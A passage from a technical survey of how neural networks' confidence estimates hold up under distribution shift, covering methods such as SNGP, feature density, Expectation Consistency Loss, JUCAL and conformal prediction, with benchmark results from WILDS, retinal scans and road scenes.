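On these images, nearly all the improvement came from the new output layer, and the safeguard against feature collapse added almost nothing. The safeguard helped more in a test on text, where a language model had to recognise requests that none of a chatbot's 150 services could handle. The probability that such a request got lower confidence than a valid one was 89.7% for the ordinary network, 94.1% with the new layer alone, 96.9% with both the new layer and the safeguard, and 96.4% for an ensemble.

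Part of the gain on images may come from ordinary recalibration. SNGP has a scale parameter, fit on held-out data, which Liu and colleagues note works much like a temperature. The ordinary network had a calibration error of 10.7% even on clean CIFAR-100 images, which suggests that its temperature had not been tuned.

The 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still ranks SNGP among the strongest single-model methods. It also notes that SNGP does not account for uncertainty about which of several quite different networks is right. An ensemble of SNGP networks captures some of this uncertainty, which may be why it did so well on CIFAR-10, but it takes as much computation as any other ensemble.

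### Density and nearest neighbours

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, kept spectral normalisation and dropped the Gaussian process. They train a classifier with a normal softmax layer, then pass the training data through it once more and record the mean $\mu_y$ and covariance $C_y$ of the features $z$ for each class $y$. The density of a new input's features is

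$$q(z) = \sum_y q(y)\,\mathcal{N}(z;\,\mu_y,\,C_y),$$

where $q(y)$ is the share of training examples in class $y$. Low density means that the input is unfamiliar and that the softmax confidence deserves no trust. At high density, the softmax can still show that the input is ambiguous, such as a digit that could be a 4 or a 9. The density is a separate score and leaves the softmax probability as it was, so it does nothing for calibration error. A designer has to choose a threshold for it by trial.

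One Gaussian per class fits poorly if a class forms several clusters in feature space, as "vehicle" might if it covers both bicycles and lorries. A simple alternative is to measure the distance from the input's features to the $k$-th nearest training example. This assumes nothing about the shape of the clusters, but the robot has to store and search the training features. Neither score can distinguish an unfamiliar input from familiar ones if the network maps them to nearly the same features.

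For a network trained on CIFAR-10, density ranked a picture of a house number as less familiar than a CIFAR-10 image 97.9% of the time, compared with 94.4% for softmax entropy and 97.7% for an ensemble of five networks. With ImageNet and difficult images from unknown classes, density scored 59.4% for a 50-layer residual network. It scored 51.7%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, for an older design without residual connections or spectral normalisation.

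Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task from predicting errors. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how often a wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. They used corrupted CIFAR-10 images and a driving simulator, where networks trained on midday scenes had to label every pixel in scenes with rain or a low sun:

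| Uncertainty score | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 78.2% | 85.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.6% | 84.3% |
| Ensemble | 85.0% | 86.3% |
| SNGP | 83.3% | 85.3% |
| Feature density | 67.3% | 46.7% |

In the driving test, feature density did slightly worse than chance. Postels and colleagues explain that features contain much information that is irrelevant to whether a prediction is right. Rain could make a whole street look unfamiliar while the network still labels the road correctly, and an ambiguous object can lie in a dense region of feature space. The test is a little unfair to Mukhoti and colleagues because it uses density alone, and they recommend combining it with softmax entropy. But a robot that stopped whenever density was low would often have stopped for pixels the network had labelled correctly.

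Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently beat softmax entropy, although it was 0.1 points behind in the driving test. They also found that stronger regularisation did not reliably improve the uncertainty estimates of distance-based methods, and suspect that pixel distance is the cause.

### Reweighting old examples

Temperature scaling normally uses only familiar data. If engineers also have unlabelled inputs from the new setting, they can give more weight to the old, labelled examples that resemble them. Under covariate shift, the correct answer for a given input stays the same, so the average of any loss $\ell$ in the new setting equals a weighted average in the old one:

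$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)], \qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

To recalibrate, an engineer chooses the temperature that minimises the weighted negative log-likelihood of the old examples. Nobody knows the two densities for camera images, so the usual approach is to train a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If this classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and $d(x)$ is the probability it assigns to $x$ being new, the weight is $d(x)/(1-d(x))$. The weights are accurate only if the second classifier is calibrated, and raising $d(x)$ from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the weight from 99 to 999.

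The weights become unstable when the distributions barely overlap, because a few old examples then get nearly all the weight. If both distributions are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and means $\delta$ apart, the average weight is 1 but the average squared weight is $e^{\delta^2}$, so $n$ weighted examples are about as informative as $ne^{-\delta^2}$ unweighted ones. For 10,000 weighted examples, that is about 3,700 at $\delta=1$, 180 at $\delta=2$ and 1 at $\delta=3$.

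Small shifts add up when there are many features. If 100 independent features each move by 0.3 standard deviations, $\delta^2$ is $100\times0.09=9$, the same as if a single feature moved by 3 standard deviations. If the old data contain nothing like the new inputs, as when a drone that has only flown by day is flown at night, there are no examples to reweight.

### Expectation Consistency Loss

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, showed that calibration can survive a shift without any matching of the two input distributions. A network's calibration carries over from the old setting to the new one exactly when, at every confidence level $s$,

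$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\bigl[P(\text{correct}\mid x)\,\big|\,s\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\bigl[P(\text{correct}\mid x)\,\big|\,s\bigr].$$

The inputs that get a confidence of 0.8 may look completely different in the two settings, as long as the network is right equally often on both groups. (This is the version for the confidence in the predicted class. Dong and colleagues also cover the full set of class probabilities.)

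Their training method takes a batch of labelled old inputs and a batch of unlabelled new ones, and groups both by confidence. An extra output layer, trained on the old labels, estimates the probability that each prediction is right. For each group, the method adds the difference between the average estimates for old and new inputs to the ordinary training loss, then updates the network. A small batch gives a poor estimate of a group's average, so the method keeps running averages from earlier batches.

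They trained networks on all but one source of images and tested them on the one left out. These are some of the calibration errors:

| Method | House numbers, small network | Cartoons, 50 layers | Sketches, large transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9% | 25.4% | 55.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 61.3% | 25.2% | 53.7% |
| Importance weighting | 63.7% | 23.7% | 32.7% |
| Training for worst-case shifts | 23.7% | 8.4% | 27.1% |
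| Artificially mixed images | 52.4% | 16.2% | 15.7% |
| Expectation Consistency Loss | 21.5% | 7.6% | 12.9% |
| Calibration with labels from the new source | 1.0% | 2.7% | 1.5% |

Temperature scaling on the old data hardly helped, and importance weighting made the results on house numbers slightly worse. The new loss did best among the methods that used no new labels, here and in most other comparisons. But its error on house numbers was still 20 times the error with new labels, so collecting labels in the new setting may be worth the effort.

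The method's weak point is the layer that estimates whether predictions are right, which was trained on old labels. If that layer is overconfident on new inputs, the method can match the averages exactly and still leave the network miscalibrated. The method also assumes covariate shift. A warehouse that changed the meaning of its coloured labels would break this assumption, and unlabelled images could not reveal the change.

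### Correcting each input separately

A robot's designer often has no data from the new setting. With labelled data from several known settings, such as five warehouses, the designer can fit a temperature for each and train a small model to predict the temperature from the network's features. A sixth warehouse then gets a suitable temperature if its lighting and floors fall between those of the other five. If it differs in a way that none of the others did, the five warehouses provide no basis for choosing a temperature.

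Joy and colleagues use held-out data from a single setting to train a small network that predicts a separate temperature for each input. The network bases the temperature on how typical the input's features are of each class. It learns to give low temperatures to predictions that are likely to be right and high ones to predictions that are likely to be wrong. Few of the held-out inputs will be unfamiliar, so the network has to extrapolate when it sets temperatures for very unfamiliar inputs.

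For ensembles, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, replace the single temperature with two constants. The problem they address is an ensemble that is slightly underconfident near its training data and overconfident far away, where any single temperature that improves one makes the other worse. If member $m$ of an ensemble of $M$ networks produces logits $f_m$, with average $\bar f$, the corrected prediction is

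$$p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\bar f + c_2 f_m}{c_1}\right).$$

The constant $c_1$ acts as a temperature and $c_2$ magnifies the members' disagreement. In an example with three members and two classes, each member's output can be written as the difference between its two logits. Near the data the differences are 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and further away they are 1, 3 and 5. The average probability is 0.88 near the data and 0.89 further away. With $c_1=1$ and $c_2=3$, the probability stays at 0.88 near the data but falls to 0.67 further away, so a trigger set at 0.80 now fires only for the input further away.

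On text classification, JUCAL lowered the negative log-likelihood by up to 15% compared with other corrections, and an ensemble of five networks corrected with JUCAL could outperform a temperature-scaled ensemble of 50. But JUCAL can only magnify existing disagreement between networks. The five networks trained without data on ice predicted almost the same stopping distance, so a similar correction for distances would have had little disagreement to magnify.

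Some recent work changes training instead. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports lower calibration error than most other methods at every corruption strength on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses the network's errors on examples kept out of training to build intervals wide enough to contain a chosen share of the true values. It leaves the network's own confidence estimates unchanged. In the split version, an engineer trains the network on one part of the data and uses it to predict the other $n$ examples, called the calibration set. Each example's score is usually the size of its error, $s_i=|y_i-\hat y(x_i)|$. For a miss rate of at most $\alpha$, the engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and sets $q$ to the one in position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. The interval for a new input is $\hat y(x)\pm q$.

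With 99 calibration examples and $\alpha=0.1$, $q$ is the 90th smallest score. If the new example comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so the interval contains the true value with 90% probability. This holds for any network and any distribution of errors, although a bad network produces wide intervals.

The argument requires the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but consecutive frames from a robot's camera usually don't, and neither does a new example from a changed environment. The 90% coverage is also only an average over inputs.

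Suppose a robot's errors in predicting its stopping distance are Gaussian with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 m. With a large calibration set, the 90% interval extends $1.645\times0.5=0.82$ m either way. Then the tyres wear down and the standard deviation doubles to 1 m. The same interval now extends only 0.82 standard deviations, and its coverage is

$$P(|Z|\le 0.82) \approx 0.59,$$

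where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. The miss rate has risen from 10% to 41%. If the standard deviation had tripled, coverage would have been 42%. The interval's width has not changed, so a trigger that fires when intervals get too wide would stay silent.

Engineers can make the width vary by dividing each error by the network's predicted standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ before ranking the scores, which gives the interval $\hat y(x)\pm q\,\sigma(x)$. This interval keeps its 90% coverage on worn tyres only if $\sigma(x)$ doubles as well, so the method still depends on the network's uncertainty rising under shift.

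### Weights for a known shift

Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restored the guarantee for cases where the inputs change in a known way. They use the same weights $w(x)$ as before. The interval's half-width for a new input $x$ is the smallest $q$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i\le q} w(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)+w(x)} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha.$$

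Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration stops were on smooth floors and 100 on carpet, and the robot moves to a building with only carpet. The weight is 0 for smooth floors and 10 for carpet. The calculation then leaves out the smooth-floor errors and gives the 91st smallest of the 100 carpet errors, as the split method would with carpet data alone.

The interval becomes infinite when there are too few calibration examples similar to the new input. With $\alpha=0.1$ and 99 calibration examples whose weights add up to 99, this happens whenever the new input's weight exceeds 11. An infinite interval is useless as a prediction, but it is a good reason to hand over control.

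The guarantee is exact only if the weights are exact, and in practice engineers have to estimate them, with the instability described above. If the network's inputs are speed and floor type, weighting does not help with the worn tyres. Neither input has changed, so every weight is 1 and coverage is still 59%. The wear changed the stopping distance for a given input, so this is not a covariate shift.

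### Learning from errors

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the assumption that the shift is known, or even that it is a covariate shift. Their method adjusts the miss rate it aims for after every prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if interval $t$ missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which widens the next interval, while a hit narrows it slightly. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the interval becomes infinite, and if it rises above 1, the interval is empty.

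Adding up the updates over $T$ predictions gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha T = \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma}.$$

An infinite interval can't miss and an empty one always does, so $\alpha_t$ stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. This bounds the right-hand side, and the share of misses tends to $\alpha$ as $T$ grows. This holds without any assumption about the data, even if an adversary chooses them.

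For $\alpha=\alpha_1=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.005$, the number of misses can exceed 10% of the predictions by at most $0.105/0.005=21$, however long the robot runs. That excess is negligible over 10,000 predictions, but it can all come at the start. Each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by only 0.0045, so the robot could miss 23 times in a row before the interval became infinite. With Gaussian errors, the first miss would widen the interval by about 1%.

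A larger step widens the interval faster after misses. With $\gamma=0.05$, three misses in a row make the interval infinite, but it then takes about seven successful predictions to become finite again. A robot that handed over control at every infinite interval would do so often, even on familiar floors. Starting at $\alpha_1=0.01$ with the small step also limits the initial run of misses to three, but makes the intervals much wider. They narrow as successful predictions raise $\alpha_t$ towards its usual level, so the lower starting value protects a robot that starts work on bad tyres better than one whose tyres fail a month later.

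The method guarantees nothing about any particular prediction. If the first miss causes the robot to fall down a staircase, it counts as one error out of $T$, and the later corrections come too late. The intervals can also meet the long-run target without being useful. For example, a method that gave infinite intervals nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time would meet the 90% target exactly.

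The update also needs the true value after each prediction. A robot that brakes can measure how far it travelled, but if it hands over control before braking, it can't check whether its interval would have contained the stopping distance. The designer then has to skip the update or guess the outcome, and the guarantee no longer covers the predictions that led to a handover.

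## 2021 to 2023: tests on real changes of place, time and instrument

Moving a robot to a new building can change the light, the floors, the camera and the mix of objects all at once, while software that blurs a photograph changes one thing at a time. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) argue in *WILDS* that results on artificial shifts do not necessarily carry over to real ones. They cite networks that coped with corrupted images but not with photographs from another collection. They also cite a training method that improved robustness on a standard set of photographs but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

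### WILDS and Shifts

WILDS is a collection of ten datasets from fields such as medicine, ecology and online commerce. In some, the test data come from places absent from the training data, such as a new hospital or new wildlife cameras. In others, every group appears in training, and researchers report the model's result on its worst group. For example, one network correctly identified land use in 55.3% of satellite images from the Americas but 32.8% of those from Africa.

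For WILDS, Koh and colleagues chose only shifts that caused a large drop in performance. They left out street scenes from different locations, for instance, because the change of location did little harm. WILDS is therefore suited to studying models under harmful changes, but not to estimating how often a change of place is harmful.

Malinin, Band and colleagues (2021), in *Shifts*, gathered industrial data for forecasting weather, translating text and predicting vehicle motion for self-driving cars. They intended the data for testing uncertainty estimates as well as accuracy, but they tested only ensembles and did not measure calibration, as Gustafsson and colleagues point out. Koh and colleagues had measured only how well models performed their tasks, so in both cases other researchers ran the calibration tests.

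### Ten methods for predicting a quantity

Gustafsson and colleagues assembled 12 sets of small images, each with one number to predict. Two sets of computer-generated images have no shift. Four more contain the same kinds of image, but their training data lacks part of the range of answers. The other six contain real images.

Five of the ten methods give an interval for every image. Conformal prediction gives all images an interval of the same width. A plain ensemble uses five networks that each predict a single value, and takes the interval's width from the spread of their predictions. A Gaussian network predicts a mean and a variance, and a Gaussian ensemble combines five such networks. In quantile regression, a network learns to predict the two ends of the interval directly. The other five methods add a rule for withholding a prediction.

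Before testing, the researchers moved both ends of each method's intervals by a constant, so that exactly 90% contained the true value on held-out images without a shift. This is itself a form of conformal prediction, and it gave all the methods the same starting point. On the two test sets without a shift, coverage stayed between 89.9% and 91.2%. On the real images, coverage was as follows:

| Quantity to predict | Training and test data | Conformal | Plain ensemble | Gaussian network | Gaussian ensemble | Quantile regression |
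|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth, from satellite images | Different African countries | 87% | 87% | 84% | 87% | 82% |
| Tumour size, from brain scans | Random split | 89% | 88% | 87% | 87% | 88% |
| Heart volume, from ultrasound | Contracted hearts, then full ones | 60% | 71% | 73% | 80% | 71% |
| Size of skin lesions | Austria, then Australia | 71% | 74% | 80% | 82% | 72% |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | Different hospitals | 84% | 81% | 59% | 55% | 68% |
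| Area of buildings, from the air | Two US cities, then rural Austria | 64% | 77% | 70% | 81% | 76% |

No method reached 90% on any of these sets, even with a rule for refusing to answer. Two of the rows, however, give little evidence about changes of place or instrument. The brain scans were split at random, so the small shortfall there is not evidence of harm from a shift. For the hearts, the researchers created the shift by training on the smaller volumes and testing on the larger ones.

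Average coverage over the six sets was 80% for the plain ensemble, 79% for the Gaussian ensemble and about 76% for each of the other three. Ensembles did best, as in 2019, but only by three or four percentage points. At 80% coverage, the true value would fall outside a robot's 90% intervals 20% of the time, twice the intended rate.

The methods ranked in the opposite order on the tissue images, and Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain why. The three that did worst there all use a network to predict the interval's width. On the held-out images, the Gaussian ensemble's intervals were wider on average than the conformal ones (1,109 against 994 pixels), but they contained far fewer of the true values at the new hospital. The networks may have predicted too little variance for tissue that a different laboratory had prepared and stained. Intervals of constant width can't fail in that way,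 although they did worst on the hearts, the skin lesions and the buildings.

The amount of harm a shift will do is also hard to predict. Gustafsson and colleagues repeated the building test with images from Vienna and a county in Washington State. They expected both places to be closer to the American cities in the training data than rural Austria was, but they saw no clear difference in coverage.

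### Refusing to answer

The other five methods output a prediction only if an uncertainty score is below a threshold, which the researchers set to accept 95% of held-out images similar to the training data. Some compute this score from the density of an image's features or their distance from the nearest training examples. Others use the variance that the networks predict or how much their predictions differ.

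In one synthetic test, networks were trained to count cells in images with 51 to 150 cells, then tested on images with 1 to 200. The Gaussian ensemble's coverage fell to 59% and the single Gaussian network's to 54%. Rejecting images by feature density raised the single network's coverage to 89% on the images that remained, but only 54% of the images did. If the test counts were spread evenly, half of the images were outside the training range, so the rule rejected most of the images it should have.

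The network's own variance was much worse than feature density for deciding which images to reject. In another version of the test, the training images had either few cells or many, with nothing in between. A threshold on the variance rejected only 3% of the test images and left coverage at 65%. A threshold on feature density rejected about half and brought coverage to 89%.

This success did not carry over to real images. On the heart images, rejection by feature density kept 71% of the images and raised the single network's coverage only from 73% to 75%. On the tissue images, it kept 91% and raised coverage from 59% to 60%. It helped more on the building images, where coverage rose from 70% to 77%, but it kept only 65% of them. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real images may need a better model of which inputs resemble the training data. They also tried spectral normalisation, which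 is meant to keep the features of different images distinct, and found no significant improvement.

Refusing the inputs on which an ensemble's members disagreed most could even lower coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. When the Gaussian ensemble applied this rule to the heart images, it answered for 69% of them, and coverage fell from 80% to 76%. This is probably because disagreement also widens the interval, which makes it more likely to contain the true value, so the rule removed many of the wide intervals. The refused images may still have had larger errors, which coverage doesn't measure.

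### Six tasks from WILDS

Seligmann and colleagues tested a wider range of Bayesian methods on six WILDS tasks. They started from a network already trained on a similar task for all but the wealth task, and the members of each image ensemble shared these starting weights except in the last layer. The table gives signed calibration errors in percentage points, with negative numbers meaning overconfidence. For wealth, the error is the average gap between actual and intended coverage at ten confidence levels.

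| Task | What changed | Single network | Ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout | SWAG | Variational inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming animals in photographs | Camera location | −14.0 | −1.5 | −13.8 | −11.7 | −9.3 |
| Land use, worst region | Year | −52.6 | −27.1 | −52.0 | −50.0 | −44.8 |
| Identifying the treatment given to cells | Laboratory batch | −26.2 | −6.1 | −28.8 | −30.1 | −4.5 |
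| Wealth, from satellite images | Country | −38.2 | −28.3 | −31.6 | −38.6 | −33.3 |
| Detecting toxic comments | Worst demographic group | −35.3 | −34.9 | −41.7 | −18.4 | −36.1 |
| Star ratings of product reviews | Reviewer | −6.7 | −5.8 | −1.9 | +3.1 | −15.4 |

On the four image tasks, ensembles were much less overconfident than single networks. They were still far from calibrated on some of them. On land use in the worst region, the ensemble was right 34% of the time with an average confidence of 61%, while the single network was right 31% of the time with an average confidence of 84%. Variational inference had a smaller error than the ensemble on the cells, but it was right on only 3.8% of the images, compared with 12.2% for the ensemble. (There were 1,139 treatments to choose from.)

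Seligmann and colleagues also built ensembles from several networks trained with the same Bayesian method. These were usually less confident than a single such network, which improved calibration if the single network was overconfident and worsened it if that network was already close to calibrated. On the animal photographs, the Laplace approximation was overconfident by 5.2 points, and an ensemble of Laplace networks was underconfident by 4.6. On moderately corrupted CIFAR-10 images, SWAG was underconfident by 3.1 points and an ensemble of SWAG networks by 11.7.

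### Overconfidence before the shift

Much of the overconfidence in these tests was not due to the shift. Seligmann and colleagues also report results on familiar data for four of the tasks:

| Task | Single network, familiar | Single network, shifted | Ensemble, familiar | Ensemble, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | −10.4 | −14.0 | – | −1.5 |
| Cells | −23.2 | −26.2 | −2.6 | −6.1 |
| Wealth | −34.8 | −38.2 | −22.8 | −28.3 |
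| Reviews | −4.9 | −6.7 | −4.0 | −5.8 |

(The published figures for the ensemble on familiar animal photographs nearly repeat those for the new locations, apparently by mistake, so the table leaves them out.)

The shift added between 1.8 and 3.6 points to the single network's overconfidence and about as much, or slightly more, to the ensemble's. The ensemble was already less overconfident on familiar data. Joy and colleagues' results on corrupted images suggest that temperature scaling might have removed some of that difference with much less computation.

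Results on the wealth task suggest how much correcting the intervals can matter. Seligmann and colleagues fixed the standard deviation of the noise in the predictions at 0.1, the value a single network had learned during training. That network's typical error was about 0.4 on familiar countries and about 0.5 on new ones, so its intervals must have been too narrow. Gustafsson and colleagues used images from the same WILDS dataset but adjusted their intervals using held-out images, and their 90% intervals covered 82% to 87% of the true values in new countries. The two groups used different networks and image sizes, so the comparison is rough.

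SNGP, which measures distance from the training data, lost the clear advantage it had on corrupted photographs. It was more overconfident than an ordinary network on the animals (−16.0 against −14.0), the cells and the toxic comments, and only slightly less overconfident on wealth and reviews. On land use it was much less overconfident (−29.4 against −52.6), but its accuracy in the worst region fell from 31% to 23%.

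Seligmann and colleagues excluded another WILDS task, finding tumours in tissue from a new hospital, from their main comparison because much of the loss of accuracy had a simple technical cause. Batch normalisation normally uses averages recorded during training. When they used averages from the current batch of test images, the accuracy gap between familiar and new hospitals disappeared and calibration improved. They used current averages in all their experiments. This is easy with a large batch of test images, but a robot that processes one camera frame at a time would have to collect some frames first.

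### Ensembles of language models

Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, for the comments and reviews, and found that ensembles brought almost no benefit. In the worst demographic group, the single model was right on 42.0% of comments and the ensemble on 41.9%, and both were overconfident by about 35 points. The researchers suspect that the ensemble members ended up nearly identical because they all started from the same pretrained weights. Shared starting weights can't be the whole explanation, because the image ensembles also shared most of theirs and did benefit. The researchers acknowledge that the failure may be specific to DistilBERT.

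The toxicity results also show that good calibration on average can hide severe overconfidence within a group. Over all comments, the single model was right 91.6% of the time and overconfident by only 1.2 points. In the worst group, its average confidence was 77%, but it was right less than half the time, even though there were only two possible answers.

SWAG roughly halved the overconfidence in the worst group, but across all comments it was underconfident by 15.2 points because it lowered confidence nearly everywhere, including where the model was usually right. Variational inference raised accuracy in the worst group to 53.7% but left the overconfidence there about the same.

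### Comparison with the sampled posterior

Izmailov and colleagues had found that a more exact Bayesian average could be less accurate on corrupted images than ordinary training. Seligmann and colleagues used the same samples to check how close each practical method comes to that average. They measured the distance between two predictions $p$ and $q$ by their total variation,

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|p_k-q_k|,$$

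which is 0 for identical class probabilities and 1 if the two predictions have no class in common. These are the results on the most strongly corrupted CIFAR-10 images:

| Method | Distance from sampled posterior | Accuracy | Signed calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.390 | 68.9% | −21.7 |
| Variational inference | 0.353 | 58.4% | −26.8 |
| Ensemble | 0.310 | 73.3% | −7.5 |
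| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.277 | 62.9% | −14.1 |
| SWAG | 0.277 | 69.6% | −1.2 |
| Ensemble of SWAG networks | 0.228 | 72.8% | +8.2 |
| Sampled posterior | 0 | 59.2% | −5.4 |

Dropout approximated the posterior more closely than the ensemble did, but it was less accurate and more overconfident. The ensemble of SWAG networks gave the closest approximation of the practical methods in the table and was clearly underconfident. Under this kind of shift, a better approximation of the posterior does not reliably improve calibration. Seligmann and colleagues mention the criticism that different sampling runs disagreed, so the distances to the posterior are uncertain.

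### Retinal scans

In *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, Filos and colleagues (2019) had networks examine photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and refer the most uncertain cases to an expert. An ensemble of dropout networks was more accurate than an ordinary deep ensemble. They warn that small standard datasets had led researchers to favour methods that do not suit large applications.

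Band and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, developed a larger set of retinal tests, which includes images unlike the training data. They judged methods by measures chosen for the medical task, whereas Seligmann and colleagues concentrated on calibration. A clinic that always refers the 20 most uncertain scans in every 100 needs only a good ranking, but calibration matters for a robot because it must use a fixed threshold, as it can't rank its current camera image against images it hasn't seen yet.

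### Road scenes

Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, tested two tasks, naming an object and drawing a box around it, on the same traffic images. They trained networks on street scenes from US cities and tested them on scenes from Germany, Canadian scenes with snow, and US scenes with simulated rain and fog. They also collected unusual versions of known objects, such as concrete mixers and seated pedestrians. The table gives calibration errors for their most robust single network, for an ensemble of five such networks, and for Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes. The single network gives no uncertainty estimate for its boxes.

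| Test images | Naming: single network | Naming: ensemble | Naming: dropout | Box: ensemble | Box: dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 29.9% | 17.1% |
| Germany | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 34.4% | 18.2% |
| Canadian winter | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 33.1% | 18.7% |
| Unusual objects | 5.7% | 4.4% | 6.7% | 27.1% | 20.6% |
| Light rain | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 28.0% | 22.8% |
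| Heavy rain | 3.2% | 1.3% | 2.8% | 28.1% | 29.6% |
| Heavy fog | 3.3% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 26.9% | 24.2% |

The single network was mostly well calibrated when naming objects. In heavy rain, its accuracy fell from 94.8% to 72.9%, but its average confidence stayed within about 3 points of its accuracy. Its training data included about 1,900 rainy images and a similar number with snow, and the researchers had also trained it on altered copies of the images, so the conditions were not entirely new to it. Its largest calibration error came on the unusual objects, where its accuracy was 89.5%. Driving in Germany caused no loss of accuracy, which fits Koh and colleagues' decision to leave changes of location in street scenes out of WILDS.

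The ranking was nearly reversed for the boxes. The ensemble's boxes were more accurate than dropout's under every shift, but dropout had the lower calibration error except in heavy rain. The ensemble's calibration error was already 29.9% on familiar images and was mostly lower under shift, so the shift did not cause the problem. Diet and colleagues trained each member to predict only the box and measured uncertainty by how much the members disagreed. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had warned against this shortcut when they introduced deep ensembles, and Gustafsson and colleagues had corrected for it with held-out images. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a common way of using ensembles than against the original method.

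### Where the 2019 ranking held

Ovadia and colleagues had found that ensembles were the best calibrated method on most shifted data. In the later tests, this held for most image tasks but not for tissue from new hospitals, the fine-tuned language model or the boxes in road scenes. Engineers can't predict the best method from the kind of shift alone, because the result also depended on the task, the network and whether anyone had corrected the confidences on held-out data.

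| What changed | Ensemble compared with a single network | Best calibrated | Did the 2019 ranking hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera location (animals) | Much better | Ensemble of dropout networks | Yes |
| Year (land use, worst region) | Better, but very overconfident | Ensemble of Laplace networks, at some cost in accuracy | Yes |
| Laboratory batch (cells) | Much better | Laplace and variational methods, with low accuracy | In part |
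| Country (wealth), intervals corrected | Slightly better | Plain ensemble and conformal prediction, almost level | Barely |
| Continent (skin lesions, buildings) | Better | Gaussian ensemble | Yes |
| Hospital (tissue) | Worse | Conformal prediction | No |
| Demographic group (comments) | The same | SWAG | No |
| Reviewer (star ratings) | Almost the same | Dropout, alone or in an ensemble | No |
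| Country, weather or unusual objects (naming) | Better | Ensemble, except in light rain | Yes |
| The same road scenes (boxes) | No figure for a single network | Dropout, except in heavy rain | No |

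## 2021 to 2026: large pretrained models

Engineers increasingly start from a large model that someone else has trained on millions of images (pretraining) and adapt it to their own task with a much smaller labelled dataset (fine-tuning). Broad pretraining might reduce overconfidence under shift because fewer inputs differ from the training data. For example, a collection of a few hundred million photographs will include many night scenes, which would be new to a network trained only on daytime photographs.

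### The case for newer architectures

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) provides the best evidence that newer models do better. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues measured 180 image classifiers on ImageNet and 78 shifted test sets. Of these sets, 75 contained images corrupted by software. Of the other three, one contained new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure, one contained artworks and cartoons of ImageNet's classes, and one contained photographs selected because a 50-layer network had misclassified them.

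The best calibrated models included vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a language model processes words, and MLP-Mixer, which also has no convolutions. Calibration generally got worse as the corruption got stronger, but more slowly for these two designs than for the others, both before and after temperature scaling. Larger models were often slightly worse calibrated on clean images and better calibrated under strong corruption. On clean images, one large vision transformer misclassified 11.8% and had a calibration error of 1.7%, while a smaller one misclassified 19.4% and had a calibration error of 1.0%.

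Ovadia and colleagues compared methods on the same kinds of network and found that calibration on data like the training data poorly predicted calibration under shift. Minderer and colleagues compared architectures instead, and found that the models with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet also had the best combination on the three sets of uncorrupted images.

They also asked whether a designer should choose the more accurate model or the better calibrated one if the system can refer uncertain cases to a person at a fixed cost. In one pair, the more accurate network's error rate was 8 percentage points lower, while the other network's calibration error was 0.9 points lower. The more accurate network had a lower total cost at every referral rate up to 70%. This comparison fixes the share of cases referred, so it is less informative about a robot with a fixed confidence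 threshold.

Scale alone does not explain the improvement. ResNeXt-WSL, trained on billions of hashtagged photographs, was worse calibrated than older networks of similar accuracy. Minderer and colleagues also pretrained one type of 50-layer network on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, its calibration errors were 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. They suspect that architecture matters more. Because they made this comparison on clean images, it does not show whether more pretraining data helps under shift.

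Small differences in their results may depend on how the researchers computed calibration error. For one family of networks, more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated depending on how many groups the researchers used when sorting predictions by confidence. When each group contains few predictions, chance differences between accuracy and confidence inflate the measured error, and they inflate it more for less accurate models.

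### Underconfidence before the shift

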